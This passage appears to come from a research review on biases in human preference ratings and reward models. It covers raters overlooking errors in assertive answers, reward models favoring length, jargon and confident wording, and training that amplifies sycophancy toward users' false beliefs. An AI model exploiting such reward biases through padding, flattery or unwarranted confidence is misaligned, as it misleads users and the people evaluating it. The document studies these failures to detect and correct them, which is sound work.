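The evidence that raters are making a mistake is stronger for assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to respond cautiously in some runs, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in others. Paid raters from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, marked errors in the answers without seeing these instructions. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

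The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error or an inconsistency with the request. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

| Instruction on tone | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: raters | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
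| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The raters found factual errors about three times as often in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, whereas the researchers found them half as often in the cautious answers. Anyone using the raters' figures to choose the more accurate style would have wrongly chosen the assertive one.

The experiment didn't hold content fixed, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. Raters may have missed fewer errors in them because short answers are easier to check, not because of their tone. The sample was also small. The researchers checked 300 answers spread over five kinds of instruction, so each of their percentages rests on about 60 answers at most, and the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be chance. Raters undercounted errors more in assertive answers than in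 cautious ones by a little over two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence but not conclusive. An advantage of the experiment is that the researchers checked the answers for errors themselves, though they had also designed it and acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

Raters marked 1.2% of the assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. Spotting repetition takes no outside knowledge, so difficulty in checking facts doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. A polished, confident manner may make people read less critically in general. Complicated language had no such effect on the detection of factual errors. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of answers with long words and technical terms and in 25.0% of very simple ones, and the raters' estimates barely differed.

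Separate groups of raters scored the answers for assertiveness and for overall quality, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.68. That doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality scores, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error that raters noticed lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. False statements in assertive answers therefore do little to lower ratings, because raters overlook most of them and penalize the rest lightly.

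### Hedging

Human raters seem slightly less likely to choose an answer that expresses uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that express doubt or certainty. Hedges such as "maybe" appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text. Text with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" also lost to plain text, by a similar margin. The researchers therefore describe a bias against uncertainty rather than toward certainty.

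These counts don't establish that the raters made a mistake. A model may hedge mostly on questions it answers poorly, so the hedged answers may have been worse even without the hedging. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so the counts don't reflect only human choices.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests why emphatic phrases add nothing. They asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", so the content of the answer couldn't affect the result. Participants chose to rely on the system nearly 90% of the time when the opening was either emphatic or plain, such as "The answer is". When it was hedged, they preferred to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A plain statement already sounds confident, even when the model doesn't claim to be sure.

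It is sensible to rely less on hedged answers if the hedging is informative. In a version of the game with feedback, where the system hedged only its wrong answers, people made the right decision 97% of the time. Unwarranted confidence did more lasting harm to these users' decisions than needless hedging. One group got five confidently worded wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds, when the wording matched the accuracy again, this group made the right decision only 86% of the time. A group that had instead seen five correct answers with needless hedges recovered to 98%.

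More recent evidence also suggests that people use hedges well when the hedges mark the right claims. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted an AI partner's wrong contributions 59% of the time. When the experimenters added a hedge to only those contributions, acceptance fell to 34%. Acceptance of correct contributions went from 79% to 74%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the partner instead hedged based on its own uncertainty estimates, it hedged 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones, and none of the resulting changes in acceptance was statistically significant.

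These experiments measured acceptance and reliance, not preference, so they can't be used to estimate how much raters dislike a well-placed hedge. They do show that a hedge on a wrong answer helps the user, and that benefit would be lost if training removed the hedge. A rater who doesn't know that the answer is wrong sees only a less satisfying text.

### Experts and crowd workers

Expertise protects against some of these errors if the expert uses it to check the answers. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a rater typically spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking each for up to ten types of error. Time and motivation may explain the researchers' higher error counts as much as knowledge does.

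The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' experience but still tended to choose longer answers. Their median comparison of two pieces of legal work took 1.9 minutes, while scoring a single answer against a rubric took 4.7 minutes. Direct comparison recovered the intended order of a pair 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scoring. Part of that advantage probably comes from length, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved time by using shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer. Agreement among the lawyers was moderate, with a lawyer's choice of quality level matching the majority of the others on the same task 66.2% of the time.

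Inattention can't explain everything that crowd workers miss. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer alongside one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text less accurate or consistent. Their bad overall impression had affected judgments that should have been independent of it. A good impression could have a similar effect, which would explain how a confident tone hides mistakes.

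Raters who first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who rated quality alone. A developer collecting training data can ask raters to do this check first, but Arena's visitors vote without it.

### Careless votes on open sites

Visitors to a public site have less reason to be careful than paid raters do. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the operators of the French government's arena, warns that some users may not read both answers and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. It adds that longer, more confident or more emoji-filled answers may win even when the information is equally good, and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference. Speed may also matter, because people may think a faster reply is more reliable.

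Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how careless voting could affect a ranking by replacing some of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes is careless.

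Random votes are a fairly mild problem, however. If one vote in ten is a coin flip, a true win rate of 70% becomes 68%, and every other win rate moves toward 50% in the same proportion. This narrows the gaps between models without favoring any of them. The five-place moves probably reflect near-ties among 64 models in a dataset of only 55,000 votes, and should shrink as more votes come in.

Careless votes that follow a surface feature don't average out. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes the longer answer, and one voter in ten picks whichever answer is longer. The wordier model wins 55% of the votes, however many people vote. That is about the share Arena's first-place model would be expected to win against the fifteenth.

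Such voters are hard to find and remove. A common method is to discard people who disagree with everyone else, but careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students, gave them unlimited time and had them compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students judged the thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. Their highest agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and several scores were below zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of models with other users' rankings instead, since people tend to agree more about models than about single answers. That requires more votes per person than even the active users in Gârbacea and colleagues' data cast.

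Filtering by agreement could even strengthen a shared bias, because people who always choose the longer answer will agree with one another more often than people who check the facts.

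## What reward models learn from biased comparisons

Because comparisons record only which answer won, a reward model can copy the raters' preference for a surface feature, exaggerate it, or learn a preference the raters never had. The last can happen when a feature merely accompanies good answers in the training data. For example, if experts write many of the best answers and also use technical terms, a reward model can learn to score technical terms highly even though raters would prefer answers without them.

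### How an audit works

An audit changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest alone. In the bread example, an auditor could put the 60-word explanation under bold headings, then check which version the reward model scores higher and which version people prefer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) summarizes such an audit with two numbers. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the changed version higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of human raters. People may have good reasons to like headings, so the target for skew is the rate at which people prefer the changed version, not 50%. The target for miscalibration is zero.

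A reward model can match human raters' skew and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose the model and the raters each prefer the changed version in half of the pairs. Miscalibration could be anywhere from 0%, if they chose it in the same half, to 100%, if they chose it in opposite halves. If their choices were unrelated, it would be about 50%.

Skew also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so if it added 0.01 for headings, an answer with headings would always beat an otherwise identical answer without them. Skew would be 100%, even though the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a win rate of only 50.2% for a gap of 0.01. An auditor also has to compare a bias with the reward for being correct to judge how much the bias matters.

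### Five features compared with people's choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For length, structure and jargon, they used 100 questions from Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language technology.

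GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to strengthen the feature. The researchers had it rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, because rewriting can change a text in other ways too. Three people judged each pair.

The four reward models, all trained on a public collection of comparisons called Skywork, had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority preferred the version with more of the feature. The last column, calculated from the published agreement rates, shows how many of the pairs with a clear majority had all three people in agreement.

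| Feature | Reward models | People | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 40 of 95 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | 56 of 98 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | slightly lower than people | about 50% | 19 of 85 |

The reward models' miscalibration relative to people averaged 39.4% over the five features. It was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and rose to about 41% for sycophancy and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. The models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they did not favor it in general, but they had failed to learn that people dislike it. They chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did, yet disagreed with the human majority on two pairs in five, which is only somewhat better than if their choices had been unrelated to people's.

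Some of this disagreement comes from the human labels. All three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs (16%), while three coin flips would match 25% of the time. People could also declare a tie, which makes full agreement less likely. No reward model could reliably match the majority on individual pairs when the labels are this inconsistent. The overall tendency is clearer, because the majority chose the longer version in only 30 of the 89 pairs, about three standard errors below half.

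Some of these preferences probably came from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork. When only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. But in the audit, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, whereas the audit tried to hold the content fixed. The researchers also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two texts. In either case, a reward model fitted to the winners would score jargon higher than people do.

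Across all the audit pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. On average, then, the reward model rewarded things that people mildly disliked, rather than just exaggerating human taste. Some of the errors may not have come from human raters, because Skywork combines several datasets and language models helped build at least one of them, OffsetBias.

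Errors that people don't share are easier to catch. If a reward model trains a policy to use jargon that people dislike, voters can mark the policy down for it. The reward models did well on structure in this audit because their ratings matched people's choices. That is fine if lists make answers easier to use. But if people overrate lists, the reward models have learned the same mistake, and an audit that uses people's choices as its reference will count the mistake as good calibration.

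The pairs also differ in more than the named feature. In the published example for length, the short version lists three benefits of exercise, and the longer one adds suitable activities and a daily duration, which some readers would find useful. In the example for vagueness, the specific version is prose and the vague one is a series of labeled points, so a reward model could score the vague one higher because of its structure. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, so those raters knew what the study was about.

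Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same audit on three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The judges favored the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models did not favor it more than people did, so findings about one kind of automated rater may not hold for the other.

### Audits with known answers

Questions with known answers make it possible to detect a bias even if people share it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on such questions, mainly in mathematics and general knowledge. Four of the models were recent, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The fifth dated from 2023 and used DeBERTa, an older kind of language model.

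| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong answer | Long correct answer beats wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
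| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The length test used grade-school math problems. The short correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184, and the long correct ones, padded by a language model, 477. DeBERTa did no better than guessing unless the correct solution was the longer one, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for length, not skill at mathematics. The four newer models sometimes preferred a shorter wrong solution, and lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

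The direction of the bias can also depend on the prompt. On the broader questions in RewardBench 2, rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B correlated with length at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Part of the correlation may be justified, since better answers are often longer. But the same reward model penalized padding in mathematics and tended to score longer answers higher elsewhere, so a length test on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict the bias on others.

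To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. They argue that a competent reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. All five models tended to rank plain answers first, correct or not. On multiple-choice math problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. There were exceptions. On one set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong one 62.6% of the time.

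The older model lost the least accuracy from hedging, but its accuracy was close to chance even without the hedge, so it could not fall much further. The newer models penalized hedging enough to cancel much of their ability to recognize a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found a much milder preference against hedging in human choices, although their data came from ordinary text rather than one fixed phrase. The penalty also depended little on how well a reward model could answer the question. Even on questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a wrong answer first, it preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged version at least 87% of the time.

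The sycophancy test added a suggested answer to the user's message. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so any switch to the user's wrong answer was a clear error. The newer models did better than DeBERTa, but AllenAI-Llama-8B still favored the suggested answer 58.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 99.6% when it was correct. DeBERTa's rate hardly depended on whether the user was right, at 63.3% for wrong suggestions and 60.2% for correct ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for an agreeable tone instead, so a reward model could match people on their measure and still favor a user's wrong answer.

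A final test varied the order of the answer options in each question. On math problems with the options written out in a sentence, DeBERTa's accuracy changed by 37 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, and the newer models' accuracy changed by 4 to 24 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap was 19 points for DeBERTa and at most 3.3 for the newer models. DeBERTa was biased toward the last option and the others toward the first. Human preferences are an unlikely explanation, because reward models' training data rarely includes multiple-choice questions.

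### Stated confidence

Reward models can also give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of better and worse answers from the original RewardBench and added a line to each answer rating its confidence from 0 to 10. Reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a high rating than with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse answer in its pair. When the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer the high one, reward models scored the worse answer above the better one much more often than they had without ratings.

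Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models probably generalized from confident wording in ordinary answers. Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the labels low, medium and high, and measured how well the label each reward model favored correlated with whether the answer was correct. The correlation, ideally 1, ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so even for the best of the five models, the favored label had a limited relationship to correctness.

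Leng and colleagues also found that language models trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high confidence ratings, while their predecessors' ratings were more spread out. They then trained Llama 3 8B with an ordinary reward model and with a version adjusted to favor high confidence only on better answers. On a test of common sense, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.17 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the adjusted one. Accuracy was about the same, at 76% and 77%.

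These models scored almost the same on two benchmarks that use LLM judges. The ordinary model scored 8.00 on MT-Bench and 14.6 on Arena-Hard, while the other scored 8.05 and 14.1. The similar scores aren't surprising, because neither benchmark requires confidence ratings. But a developer who looked only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect a difference in calibration.

The evidence that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons with the pre-RLHF model. Accuracy rose in all nine, and a model that is nearly always confident becomes better calibrated just by being right more often.

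Overconfidence also has sources other than reward models built on preferences. A reward that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one never penalizes a confident guess, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary training with such rewards harmed calibration. In experiments with three small models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that the reward formula generally determined how overconfident the trained model became. Some overconfidence is present before this training starts. The three models examined in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, and were highly confident even when wrong. Training with a reward for good calibration reduced the calibration error, but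 their confidence ratings still clustered at a few high values.

### Reward models and Arena scores

Reward models may favor the overall style of particular language models as well as single features. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of that model's writing, relative to the others, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

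In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of bias by comparing rewards with Arena scores. They had reward models score 24 language models' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval. Language models with higher Arena scores generally received higher rewards, but some received far higher rewards than their Arena scores would predict. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model further trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO.

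Its Arena score was 1,216, against 1,273 for GPT-4o mini, so by Arena's formula it should win 42% of their contests. Zhu and colleagues converted the difference between the two models' rewards on each question into a win probability and averaged the results. To compare the outcome with Arena, they defined

mismatch = |P_reward − P_Arena| / max(P_Arena, 1 − P_Arena)

where P_reward is the win rate implied by the rewards and P_Arena the one implied by the Arena scores. For one Skywork reward model the mismatch was 0.639, which corresponds to an implied win rate of about 79% instead of 42%. Three of the other four reward models had mismatches between 0.51 and 0.55, and the last had 0.16.

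With the Skywork reward model, the mismatch for Gemma-2-9b-it without the SimPO training was only 0.155. Zhu and colleagues also scored all 228 models that have answers on AlpacaEval and found many small preference-optimized models near the top of the reward rankings. They suspect shared training methods or datasets are responsible. If so, a second reward model is not an independent check on a policy trained with the first, because both may reward the same habits.

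Zhu and colleagues use this comparison to correct reward models, assuming that an ideal reward model's scores would agree closely with Arena's. This makes Arena's voters the standard of quality. In the two-feature model, an Arena score reflects q + w·s, where w is the weight that voters give the feature. If a reward model gave the feature more weight than voters do, the comparison would show a mismatch and the correction could remove the excess, but if its weight were exactly w, there would be no mismatch, however much the voters overrated the feature.

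The correction had uneven effects on surface features. Before it, emoji appeared 2.38 times as often in the answers the reward model preferred as in those it rejected. Afterward the ratio was 0.61. The ratio fell from 1.24 to 0.87 for bold text, but rose from 1.17 to 1.21 for exclamation marks and stayed close to 1.05 for length. The method lowers all of the overvalued model's rewards by the same amount, so it mainly affects whatever distinguishes that model from its opponent, and it reduces the credit for good content as well as for emoji.

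Arena scores also change over time, so the reference depends on when someone reads the leaderboard. In a later version, the gap between the two models had shrunk from 57 points to 38, which raised the expected win rate from 42% to 45%. This change made little difference to the corrected reward model.

### Why accuracy on held-out votes cannot reveal a shared bias

Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it scores the preferred response higher in comparisons left out of training. But the labels on these comparisons have the same bias as the training labels, so the test can't reveal that bias.

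In the worked case with two features, a developer who chose between reward models by held-out accuracy would reject one that measured quality perfectly in favor of one that had learned the raters' values exactly. On random pairs of answers from the model before training, the reward model that had learned the raters' values would predict about 80% of their votes, the best possible result when votes are this noisy. The one that measured quality would predict only about 47%, slightly worse than guessing, because those raters often choose the worse answer for its presentation.

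A test for shared bias therefore needs labels from another source. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer correct answers to wrong ones. For open-ended questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors inserted, and people checked both. For code and mathematics, programs and known solutions separated right answers from wrong ones. A fourth group of questions tested safety, such as whether a reward model prefers a refusal over a response that gives dangerous instructions.

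Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one gives nine combinations. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the better answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that relied only on style and favored elaborate answers would be 100% accurate on the easy comparisons and 0% accurate on the hard ones.

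The top-ranked reward model, an earlier one from Skywork, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Not every reward model favored the elaborate style. SOLAR, a DPO-trained model in the top 20, scored higher on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%).

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The extra clause changed the score about 19 times as much as the factual error did.

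Some hard comparisons change more than style. On open-ended questions, the short correct answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones more than 400, so a reader might reasonably prefer the more detailed answer despite an error. This objection is weaker for mathematics and code, where the short versions kept most of their length and the top-ranked reward model still failed on about 70% of hard comparisons.

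RM-Bench results also suggest that Arena votes are a poor way to teach a reward model to distinguish a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained on 60,000 comparisons from different sources. The one trained on Anthropic's HH dataset averaged 60.1% on RM-Bench, while the one trained on Arena votes from 2023 averaged 52.2%, close to guessing. When Zhu and colleagues trained their Skywork reward model further on a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes, its RM-Bench average fell from 69.9% to 60.4%. Voters' taste for presentation can't explain the whole loss, since the largest drop was on safety questions, from 95.9% to 71.7%.

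The problem RM-Bench identified persists in newer measurements. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on the hard comparisons before applying their own correction. The models averaged 52.5% overall, but much of that came from safety questions, where they averaged 84.7%. On open-ended questions they averaged 26.1%.

The same researchers built another test, Arena-StyleConflict, from a public set of 140,000 Arena votes. They looked for single-turn English conversations without code in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the voter had chosen the shorter answer. The five reward models agreed with the voter in 32.8% of these pairs on average, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

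The way the researchers selected the pairs makes that figure look worse than it is. Suppose that for some kind of question, 60% of voters choose the longer answer. A reward model that had learned this perfectly would score the longer answer higher every time. Arena-StyleConflict would keep only votes from the other 40%, and the reward model would get every one of them wrong. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. Telling whether a reward model overvalues length compared with voters would also require results on the matching pairs in which the longer answer won. Even that test could not show whether the voters themselves overvalue length, because its labels would be Arena votes.

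## What optimization does with a biased reward

A reward model's biases reach users when a developer trains a policy to score highly on it. The earliest detailed measurements of this effect concern answer length. Researchers had known for years that answers get longer during RLHF, but mostly attributed it to a quirk of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from the extra length.

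### From a slight preference to much longer answers

Singhal and colleagues started from small Llama models that could already follow instructions and used three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the winner was the answer with more upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, a language model followed instructions to write better and worse replies, so no person judged them.

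| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
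| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference for longer answers grew most on WebGPT. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the comparisons (0.23 log-odds). But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, so length accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Training against that reward model more than doubled the average answer length.

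To see why the reward model exaggerated the preference, Singhal and colleagues tracked its predictions on individual comparisons during training. Most stayed close to even odds. The few comparisons it predicted confidently mostly fit the rule that the longer answer wins, and most of its confident mistakes were on comparisons where the shorter answer had won. This is probably because length is a clue on every question, while the facts that make an answer right differ between questions. On WebGPT, the finished reward model agreed with the human choice 61.5% of the time, less than six points better than always picking the longer answer.

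The "share not due to length" comes from sorting answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each bin. The 2.0% for WebGPT is fragile because answers before and after training differed so much in length that few bins contained both. A run with three times the KL penalty kept the average length to 120 tokens, which allowed a fairer comparison. The share in that run was 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

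Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L was a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained this way beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and each win rate comes from 500 questions, so differences of one or two points could be chance.

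Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Without a KL penalty, the length reward produced 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. The experiment shows that, as these judges saw it, the learned reward achieved little that a one-line length formula couldn't. It leaves open whether the longer answers were more useful to readers.

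### Later work on length

Length growth has persisted in newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The model's answers on the Arena-Hard-Auto test grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the reward was rescaled to account for length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. In 2023, none of the changes Singhal and colleagues made to PPO stopped answers from growing. The newer result shows that a model can gain a lot in measured preference without writing longer answers, though an LLM judge supplied the score and may have rewarded other surface features.

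The pairwise format may reintroduce a length bias. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used a reward model trained to counteract this bias. DPO and SimPO, which convert the model's scores into comparisons, still produced policies with a length bias. Two methods that learn directly from the scores produced much less of it. This may be because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so a policy can learn to favor length from a longer answer's narrow win.

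Not all growth in answer length comes from the reward. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the way some training losses weight tokens favors a particular length, even when the reward depends only on correctness. The choice of training problems also affects length. One model's answers grew when it trained on a mixture of two problem sets, but became very short when it trained on just one of them. A model becoming wordier during training is therefore not, by itself, evidence that raters like long answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that the studies tracing growth to preferences come from chat, and that nobody had tested whether length inflates the measured quality of models that also read images.

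### When training increases agreement

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, but the same mathematics applies to it. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their covariance formula then says that training increases agreement on a prompt if and only if

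Cov(A, e^(r/β)) > 0

over the starting model's answers. In words, agreeing answers must be overrepresented among those with high rewards.

The same result gives the size of the change:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M_agree / M_correct

Here M_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the average over its correcting answers. Suppose the two groups' rewards have the same spread and differ only by 0.23 in favor of agreement, the gap that matches a 55.7% preference. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise almost tenfold and the trained model agrees 71% of the time. If β is 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, it agrees 99% of the time. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a slight preference in the labels can become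 a model's usual behavior.

When training is gentle, only average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Stronger training can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers have the higher average. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of correcting answers have 0 and an excellent 5% have 3. At β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise by 39%. At β = 0.5, where training is stronger, they fall by about two-thirds because training heavily favors the few excellent corrections.

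Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This average is different from how often agreement wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so poor that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower. Counting wins in a preference dataset therefore only imperfectly predicts what gentle training will do.

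Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that labels collected this way produce more sycophantic models. If they are right, Arena's votes would be especially prone to the problem, since its visitors vote on answers to their own prompts.

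Working conditions could also give raters a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may shift raters' choices in one direction. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on it.

### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested their account by adding a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers supporting the mistake had the higher average reward. The proportion was similar for reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

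They then split the prompts by the direction of this gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different language model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Choosing answers by a reward that favors agreement should produce more agreement, but the test also showed that a gap measured on one model's artificially prompted answers predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers.

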